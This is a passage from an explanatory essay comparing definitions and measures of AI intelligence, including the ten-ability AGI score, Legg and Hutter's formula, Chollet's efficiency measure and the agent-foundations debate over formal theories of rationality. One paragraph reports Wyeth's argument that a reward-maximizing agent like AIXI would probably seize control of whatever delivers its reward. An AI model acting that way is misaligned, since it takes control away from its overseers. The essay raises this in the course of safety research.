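| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
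| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Pick the higher of two notes | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has parts, each with its own weight. Within on-the-spot reasoning, for example, finding a hidden rule from examples counts for 4%, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs for 2% each, and planning for 1%. The last 1% is for adaptation, which includes sorting cards by an unstated rule when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation.

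Both models are old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The uneven profile is more informative than the totals. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models did best where large amounts of training text help, and failed completely at storing new memories. Developers often work around this by giving a model a long record of earlier conversations to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a missing ability and break down on tasks that last for weeks. By Legg and Hutter's measure, however, an agent that rereads notes is as intelligent as one that remembers if it earns as much reward, because the formula does not depend on how an agent works inside.

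The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Assessors choose the best tests available and grade the answers themselves. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the test, but two assessors may give the same model different scores.

### Weights and averages

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally, but accept that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 earned 97% of the available marks for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 40% of the marks for the other seven abilities. If the first three together counted for 60% of the total, its score would be 74%. If they counted for 15%, it would be about 49%. These weights play the same role as 2<sup>−*K*</sup> in the Legg–Hutter formula, and changing them can likewise change which system ranks higher. Readers can easily see and dispute these weights, whereas few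 people could say which environments a reference machine weights most heavily.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking an average at all, because strength in one ability can then hide the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give the example of a system that could score 90% and be unable to remember anything from one day to the next, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would avoid this problem, but GPT-5's zero for memory storage would then reduce its total to zero, the same as GPT-4's, despite its progress in other abilities.

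Later frameworks make different selections from the same theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with a list of 16 that the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had drawn from the human research. Six of the 16 are missing from the ten, including smell, touch and control of movement. Hendrycks's team deliberately left out physical abilities to measure minds rather than the quality of their sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores a system 0, ½ or 1 in each domain and includes a sensory and motor domain, on the grounds that having a body is central to human thought. A chatbot with no body could therefore reach the top score on the ten abilities but not on this framework.

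*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out rules for judging claims about AGI, identifies an advantage in taking the list of abilities from psychology. The abilities were settled before anyone tested a machine on them, so a developer can't narrow the list to what its own system does well. But the paper adds that breadth here means covering many domains, and does not include coping with conditions unlike any the system has met.

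### A theory of human differences

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another, so it may miss abilities that everyone shares. If all adults got the same score on a test, that score couldn't correlate with any other, and the statistical method wouldn't identify an ability behind it. For example, every healthy adult knows that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. Testing this knowledge wouldn't help tell adults apart, but a machine might lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues add some tasks of this kind, such as judging whether the events in a short video are physically possible, but the theory provides no way to determine when they have added enough.

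Machines may also have one ability but lack another that goes with it in people. GPT-4 earned full marks for writing and none for tasks such as working out the missing letter in a word. Legg and Hutter had raised a similar objection to giving machines human intelligence tests. When a person solves a puzzle about shapes, we can assume that she isn't just a collection of programs for solving common test puzzles. A machine that was just such a collection could get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

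However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train them. This suggests that machines, too, have something like a general factor behind their scores, but it doesn't show that their abilities divide into the same ten groups as human ones.

The objection is also weaker against a definition of human-level AI than against a definition of intelligence. Human abilities are the right things to test when asking whether a machine can match an educated adult, even if they are a poor guide to how the machine works. A low score does not show that the machine has little intelligence of any kind.

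### Scarce resources and efficient learning

Two other definitions draw on both approaches. They don't assume a human mind, but they include real minds' limits and need to learn.

In 1995, the computer scientist Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system in this sense has limited computing power, has to answer in time, and may face problems that its knowledge doesn't fully cover. A program that sorts a list by a fixed method is not intelligent in this sense, because it has all the knowledge and time it needs.

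Legg and Hutter quote this definition and call limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every possible machine has such limits, there is no need to mention them, and that if someone discovered a far more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

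The second argument is a strong reason not to treat scarcity as part of the meaning of "intelligence". The first is weaker, because assuming limits changes which designs look good. With unlimited time, the best way to play chess is to search every game to the end, which makes chess masters' knowledge of patterns useless. Someone who leaves limits out of a definition and adds them later may therefore start from the wrong design, as Russell and Subramanian suspected much AI research had done. Wang's definition focuses on the right problem but provides no scale for comparing two systems.

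In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure considers how well the system performs on unfamiliar tasks relative to its built-in knowledge and its experience. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10 million. By this measure, the first is much more intelligent. Skill at chess alone is not evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules.

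Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles apply this idea by using tasks that a system is unlikely to have seen before. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games, but a system's score can be hard to interpret because it can depend on the software that connects the system to the games. For example, a model might solve 60% of the games with the same simple software that every other model uses, but nearly all of them with software its developer designed to help it keep track of what has happened.

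The gap between the two figures raises the same issue as the long records used in place of memory. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the extra software might be a contortion that hides a weakness in the model. Legg and Hutter's definition treats the model and its software as one agent, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Neither figure is quite what Chollet defined, because calculating efficiency also requires knowing how much relevant knowledge and experience the model had before it started. The novelty of the games is meant to keep that amount small, but the score alone doesn't show how small it was.

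### Counterexamples

A definition can classify cases badly, even though it can't be false in the way a prediction can. A giant look-up table is a hard case for Legg and Hutter's definition. Leike and Hutter point out that a program can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do in every situation up to some sufficiently late step. After that it can repeat one action forever, because later rewards add very little. Legg and Hutter must call this table highly intelligent. Wang and Chollet would count it as a counterexample to the formula, since the table adapts to nothing and had all its skill from the start.

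AIXI is the corresponding counterexample to Wang's definition. It learns from experience and does at least as well as any other agent under its own weighting of environments, but the definition excludes it because it has all the computing power it needs. Wang can accept this and say that such an agent doesn't need intelligence. People who think of intelligence as the ability to get things right will find that answer strange.

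A score based on the ten abilities can overstate or understate intelligence. Separate programs, each built for one kind of test, might together score 100% and still fail at a task the tests didn't anticipate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch systems that have memorised the answers, which would expose a crude collection of such programs but perhaps not a good one. Conversely, a brilliant mathematician who is deaf would lose most of the 10% for auditory processing. That is acceptable if 100% is only a threshold for machines to reach, but it means the score can't be read as a measure of how intelligent someone is.

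Chollet's definition has most trouble with systems that have already finished learning. A machine might need a thousand times more practice than any person to learn medicine, law and engineering, but then be able to solve nearly every problem people bring to it. By his measure, it may be less intelligent than a child who picks up card games quickly. Chollet would say that the machine has skill and the child has intelligence. This distinction helps predict which of them will cope with something new, but an employer who needs a bridge designed would still choose the machine.

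## Whether intelligence has a compact formal theory

Every definition of intelligence proposed so far gives wrong results in some cases, and researchers disagree about whether a better formula exists. Some expect a short mathematical theory, like those for motion and computation. Others think intelligence depends too heavily on the details of each mind and its surroundings. The question matters especially in agent foundations, a field that seeks a mathematical understanding of agents in general, mostly to help make advanced AI safe.

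### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and the total stays the same in a collision. If a 2 kg ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg ball and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, whatever the balls are made of. Fitness is roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. Biologists need the concept, but no simple equation gives a beetle's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the beetle's whole body, its genes and its environment.

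Ngo named the view that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality", by analogy with moral realism, and said he doubted it. He thought people who hold it find several other ideas natural, including that there is an ideal decision theory and that evidence fixes how confident a reasoner should be, even one with limited computing power. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on the dispute that followed, has "something like" in its title because the participants couldn't agree on what the dispute was about.

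Ngo meant to explain his doubts more than to prove them right, but he argued that the intelligent systems we can examine (people, animals and neural networks) are all messy. Most human thinking consists of noticing patterns and linking vague concepts, which nobody knows how to formalise. Most things are hard to describe with exact formulas, so without special evidence we should expect the same of intelligence. The best evidence that intelligence can be formalised is that human minds cope with many subjects they didn't evolve to handle. Ngo replied that animals can also thrive in new environments, and this doesn't make fitness any easier to formalise.

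Several critics replied that fitness is a poor example of something that resists mathematics. Suppose green beetles leave an average of *w*<sub>1</sub> offspring and brown ones *w*<sub>2</sub>. If *p* is the share of green beetles now, their share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{p\,w_1}{p\,w_1 + (1-p)\,w_2}$$

If green beetles average 1.1 offspring and the others average 1.0, green beetles go from 50% of the population to 52.4% in one generation and to 72% in ten. The law is short, but it assumes that generations never overlap and that offspring inherit their parents' colour. Applying it also requires counting offspring to find these averages.

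The AI researcher Daniel Filan expected a theory of bounded rationality to be about as neat as electromagnetism, whose equations also need measured inputs, such as how each material responds to an electric field. He would have been discouraged by a theory only as precise as current explanations of why the Industrial Revolution began in England. If he is right about the range of possibilities, the dispute is largely about how much a theory of intelligence would leave to measurement.

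### Laws for minds in general

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to create infra-Bayesianism, thinks that messy minds are no evidence against a simple theory of minds in general. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all those on all the planets. But we can expect a fairly simple account of which shapes continents can take. Her argument has five steps:

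1. A theory can't be simpler than the description that picks out its subject.
2. Picking out one particular thing takes a lot of detail, while picking out a general class takes little.
3. "All possible minds" is an extremely general class.
4. By Occam's razor, we should expect a theory to be about as simple as its subject allows.
5. So we should expect a simple theory of minds in general, though not of the human brain.

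She adds that rationality is in some sense more fundamental than physics, because physicists rely on it to choose between theories.

The fourth step is the weakest. The rules of chess fit on a page and a definition of perfect play takes a few more lines, yet nobody has a short theory that identifies the winning positions. Ngo similarly pointed out that mathematicians can analyse noughts and crosses completely, but mathematics is far more complicated than the game. Likewise, physicists may depend on rationality to do physics without rationality being simple.

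Another participant in the debate had shared Kosoy's view but abandoned it after thinking about algorithms. The usual way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Other methods take about *n*<sup>2.8</sup> or even *n*<sup>2.4</sup>, but they are more complicated. Perhaps better minds are also more complicated, with no simple best one to find. Kosoy replied that mathematicians will probably find either a comprehensible method that nobody can improve on, or a proof that methods grow endlessly longer as they get faster. Both would be theories of how speed depends on the length of a program. This is a good answer for someone who wants to understand intelligence, but a proof that no simple best method exists would be little help in building it. Kosoy accepts that in that case advanced AI would probably take much longer, because evolution's search used more resources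 than engineers can easily match.

Her best evidence that useful general laws exist is computational learning theory, in which researchers prove how well a learner will do on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a learner considers a finite set *H* of rules and picks one that fits all of *m* random examples. A rule that is wrong more than a share *ε* of the time has a chance of at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup> of fitting them all. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the learner's rule is wrong at most a share *ε* of the time if

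$$m \ge \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With a million candidate rules to choose from, 369 examples are enough to be 99% sure that the chosen rule has an error rate of at most 5%. This holds whatever the rules are about.

The same formula is almost useless for neural networks. A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers can express up to 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> rules, so the formula requires about 440 million examples. Networks of that size learn to read handwritten digits from 60,000. Better formulas exist, but Ngo noted that, as far as he knew, learning theory had played no important part in the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks). Kosoy claimed that it had played a minor part, since some deep-learning methods adapt older ones that came with proofs. She also thinks the field is just young, and points out that people built engines before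 anyone had worked out thermodynamics.

Kosoy doesn't expect the mathematics to cover everything. She compares knowledge of intelligence to a tower with the most general theory at the bottom. Results about what agents can do in polynomial time belong there, because they hold for almost any kind of computer. A result about a method that takes 245*n*<sup>3</sup> steps on a particular machine belongs on a higher and messier floor, and facts about a system's sensors and goals go higher still. She thinks the danger from advanced AI comes from a very general property of systems that optimise, so safety research needs the more general theory on the lower floors.

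Her model for this is cryptography. In the 1960s, someone could have called it a messy craft for which theory was nearly useless. Cryptographers now prove that many protocols are secure if a few well-studied conjectures are true. This is the best precedent for formal work on safety, since cryptographers also have to guard against failures that are too harmful to discover by trial. But they design their protocols so that the proofs apply, whereas nobody designs the computations inside a trained neural network, which makes it much harder to say what a proof about one should assume.

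### The limiting case

By 2020, Ngo thought he had put his original question badly. He restated the core disagreement as how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can teach us about the AI systems whose behaviour worries us. He accepted that intelligence might still have regularities, just as physicists found laws relating voltage and current before they knew about electrons. But he doubted that "perfect rationality" means anything. He compared it to perfect fitness, which he thought makes no sense even though we have a theory of evolution and can say that one animal is fitter than another.

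Limits are sometimes informative. Ngo himself mentions Einstein, who reasoned about what happens at extreme speeds. The ideal gas law is exact only as a gas's density approaches zero, but it is off by well under 1% for the air in a room, and engineers can rely on it because they know the size of the error. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how far a real system is from AIXI, or knows whether the gap shrinks steadily as systems improve. In chess, the limit is two perfect players who would agree on the result before the first move, which doesn't help explain how one grandmaster beats another.

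Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Marcus Hutter on AIXI, uses the limit for a narrower purpose. AIXI plans to maximize its reward, so he concludes from its definition that it would probably seize control of whatever delivers the reward. This is reason to worry about any very capable system that plans the same way. Wyeth is more comfortable using such models to predict that a safety plan will fail than that it will succeed. Showing that a plan will succeed requires knowing that the model still holds after vast increases in intelligence.

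Abram Demski, a co-author of the theory of bounded inductive rationality, objected that agent foundations isn't mainly a study of the limit. He said researchers inherited the idea of a perfect agent from Bayesian theory and have been trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction, for instance, deals with reasoners that never finish calculating. Ngo agreed that this was a point in the field's favour but still doubted the method, since adapting an ideal won't achieve much if the ideal was incoherent.

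### Building on an imprecise theory

Demski also denied that the value of formal work depends on Ngo's question. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but he still wanted a theory of it. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness, but they understand living things far better because of the theory of evolution. He hoped for a comparable theory of agents.

Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence alone excludes no behaviour, replied that a theory can be fascinating and still be the wrong tool. Someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should give one to an animal and see what happens, rather than study reproductive fitness. *Something like realism about rationality* sets out his case as three premises:

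1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

A level here is a layer of ideas that people can use without thinking about the layer below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python doesn't have to think about how the processor adds, which is why programmers can build a search engine on top of billions of logic gates. Small failure rates add up quickly over many levels. If each level behaves as expected 90% of the time, independently of the others, ten levels all do so only about 35% of the time. If each does so 99.99% of the time, all ten do about 99.9% of the time.

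One reply was that people have built successful companies and governments on very loose theories of management and liberty. Shah answered that these companies and governments were only one level above the theories. A better reply is that a theory doesn't have to be exact if its users know its margin of error. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because engineers allowed for failures when they designed the levels above. Shah agreed that this would help but expected the margins in a theory of rationality to be too wide to be useful, as they usually are in theories of why deep learning works.

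Demski suggested another way to gain confidence, based on computer security. Designers of secure systems look for an argument that needs only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict exactly what an attacker will do. Shah responded that the assumptions have to be about the system that someone actually builds.

The wiki entry strengthens Shah's case by adding that even a precise theory would be hard to apply to AI systems that weren't built from it. This point doesn't depend on whether intelligence is like momentum or fitness. Developers currently make advanced systems by training neural networks, so applying a proof about ideal agents to these systems requires a further argument that the trained network resembles such agents. Demski's reply to this kind of worry is partly a judgement about risk. He was pessimistic about theory arriving in time, but even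 more pessimistic about making powerful AI safe without it.

### Studying agents without experiments

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) makes an unusually bold case for armchair methods. Altair spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard to imagine how an experiment would be relevant. He starts from the idea that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of. For example, a method for sorting names works as well with slips of paper as on a computer.

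In most sciences, people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks AI researchers have the opposite problem. They know the laws, namely the mathematics of computation and the design of learning algorithms, and want to know what will happen as a result. Since they have also spent their lives among agents, he concludes that they lack understanding rather than data, much as a mathematician with all the axioms may still lack a proof. The agents he most wants to understand also don't exist yet. He thinks it would be a mistake to build one to study, because he expects such agents to be deadly by default, and he thinks existing models don't show the phenomenon.

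Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation. People invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built machines that could run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. Altair also cites Alan Turing's 1936 paper as an attempt to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter disputed this, recalling from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic and that his practical work came later. Altair said he wasn't confident of his version. If the commenter is right, Turing's paper is still an example of very useful theory developed without experiments, but not of someone deliberately developing such theory for a practical purpose.

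One commenter objected that Altair's examples are a selected sample. Computation is famous partly because it turned out to have such a neat theory. Attempts to find one for many other intuitive ideas have all failed, and most elegant mathematics never has any practical use. So the success of computability theory is weak evidence about agency, unless there is some independent reason to think computation and agency are alike. Another commenter replied that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that much of relativity, information theory and logic came from thought experiments and mathematics. The critic answered that scientists kept the successful theories because they checked them against observations.

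The same critic also asked why nobody tests the theory on the agents we already have. People are fairly intelligent and partly agent-like, and language models can easily be questioned thousands of times. A theory that makes no predictions about either is untested, and there is little reason to trust it about the first really powerful systems. Which parts of human behaviour fit the description of an agent pursuing goals is also an empirical question. Another commenter compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter is also out of reach of experiments.

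Altair replied that his critics had taken him too literally. By "experiments" he meant things like training a network, not all contact with reality, and he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world. He wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years he doesn't have one, so there is nothing to test yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if the theory took several more years.

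This is a reasonable defence of an unfinished project, but it removes most of his disagreement with his critics, since he now agrees that current systems could count against the finished theory. His method also does little to prevent years of work on the wrong definitions, which an early test on people or language models might expose. His claim that existing models don't show what he wants to study gets harder to defend as they improve. One of them has already strengthened Kosoy and Pathak's theorem about robust bandits. That is evidence of mathematical skill more than of agency, but a system that can do research is a much better subject for testing theories of agents than anything available a few years earlier.

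### Three tests for a useful theory

Wyeth has proposed three standards for judging whether a formal theory of intelligence is likely to be useful:

- Robust definitions: arbitrary choices in the model should make little difference, and its results should degrade gently when its assumptions are slightly false.
- Self-optimisation: an agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves unspecified.
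- Continuous relaxation: the theory should have a smooth version that a computer can improve through many small adjustments, since nearly all modern machine learning works that way.

Solomonoff induction, which predicts by giving shorter programs more weight, does well on the first. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, but the choice of machine matters less as observations accumulate. Even if the true hypothesis is 20 bits longer than its rival on one machine, the two will have equal weight after 20 observations if the true one gives each observation twice the probability that the rival does.

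It also does well on self-optimisation. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the predictions approach 70% as the tosses accumulate, without anyone supplying that number. The guarantee requires that a computable process produce the data, a weak assumption by the standards of the field.

Like logical induction, the exact method works with separate programs, so it has no smooth version of its own. Wyeth argues that transformers, the networks behind most language models, serve as one. Developers train them to predict the next word from all the previous ones, which is an instance of the problem that Solomonoff induction solves in the ideal case. A commenter on Altair's essay cites two results in support. Language models can predict sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution reasonably well without extra training, and Peter Bloem found that training a model on similar artificial data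 also improved its predictions of ordinary text. The commenter admits that the connection is very loose.

So Solomonoff induction passes two of the tests and arguably passes the third. But a theory can pass these tests without having helped anyone, and engineers did not derive transformers from Solomonoff induction. Their resemblance may explain why transformers work, but it would be more impressive if someone used it to design a better network.

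The tests also treat usefulness and elegance as separate qualities. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that makes choices, but loses robustness in doing so, since a bad reference machine can keep it from ever learning better. Wyeth contrasts AIXI with the Markov decision process, which assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. He finds the Markov decision process much less elegant and much more limited than AIXI, but thinks it has probably been far more useful, because many games and similar tasks fit it exactly and its assumption makes fast algorithms possible.

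### Starting from the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks researchers should look for a theory in the brain, the one working example of general intelligence. In a series of essays begun in 2022, he divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex and cerebellum and by his estimate makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts life with little useful content and learns the rest from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, gets its wiring from the genes and supplies drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for company.

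Byrnes argues for studying the brain because engineers may one day reproduce the learning system's general methods without understanding the rest. They would then have a machine that learns as people do but has whatever drives they give it. He therefore wants to know how the steering system makes most people care about one another, since a designer might want to copy that too. A theorem about ideal agents can't answer this question, because the question is about one particular design that evolution produced.

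Byrnes accepts that adult minds are messy but attributes most of the mess to what they have learned. The size of the human genome gives this some support, since its roughly three billion letters would fit in 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genes can't specify each one and must rely on more general rules. But 750 megabytes is a generous upper limit, and a theory of that length would not be compact. A short learning rule may also produce something that has no short description. The program that trains a language model can be a few hundred lines long, while the trained model consists of billions of numbers that researchers struggle to interpret.

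The division between the two systems is also open to dispute. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so at least some skills don't come from practice. Byrnes can assign such skills to the steering system, but the more he assigns to it, the less of the brain's ability his simple learning methods explain. His case for urgency also assumes that future AI will resemble the brain in the relevant ways. One participant in the debate over Ngo's essay observed that engineers built aeroplanes that fly faster than any bird without understanding most of how birds work.

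### Minds as coalitions

Ngo eventually changed his mind. In a comment on Altair's essay, he wrote that he now held something very close to the view he had once called realism about rationality, and that researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. This view is still far from expecting a single equation. He agreed with another commenter that a rich field of study already exists, including Turing on computation and Darwin on evolution, and he would add game theory as a central part of it.

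He also doesn't expect the standard Bayesian theory to be the answer. One of his objections is that Bayesians give credences to propositions, which are either true or false, whereas much of what people know consists of models that are partly true. The Earth's radius is about 6,378 km at the equator and 6,357 km at the poles, so "the Earth is a sphere" is false, and a Bayesian should have almost no credence in it. It is still a very good model for planning a flight. A Bayesian can ask instead whether the Earth is within 1% of a sphere, which it is. This works when people know which errors matter and how to measure them, but it is much harder for a model such as "people are selfish".

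Ngo himself proposes thinking of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals and beliefs. He hopes one theory could then cover minds, companies and countries. The obvious starting point is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group and all its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

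A weighted sum is a poor way to make decisions for a coalition whose members can exaggerate their preferences. Suppose one part of a woman values running this evening at 8, and another part values playing the piano at 6. With equal weights, she should run. But the musical part can win by claiming that the piano is worth 10, and the other part will then claim 12 for running. One remedy is an auction in which the higher bidder gets the evening and pays the lower bid from a budget that it also needs for future evenings. If the running part bids 8 and the musical part bids 10, the musical part wins but pays 8 for something worth 6 to it, so it does better to bid honestly.

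Such an agent may not maximise expected utility. If her two parts care equally, an equally weighted sum of their utilities makes her indifferent between running, playing the piano and tossing a coin to decide. A coalition that values fairness will strictly prefer the coin, which violates the independence axiom. Under Ngo's theory, this preference would be a good way for conflicting parts to decide together, while under the standard theory it is a mistake.

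Logical induction is already a coalitional theory of belief, since its credences are the prices at which many competing traders buy and sell. But Garrabrant and colleagues specify the traders. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts of a person or a neural network, and a modeller who can freely choose the parts and their strengths could explain any decision. The coalitional view will be testable only when researchers can identify the parts independently of the choices they are supposed to explain.
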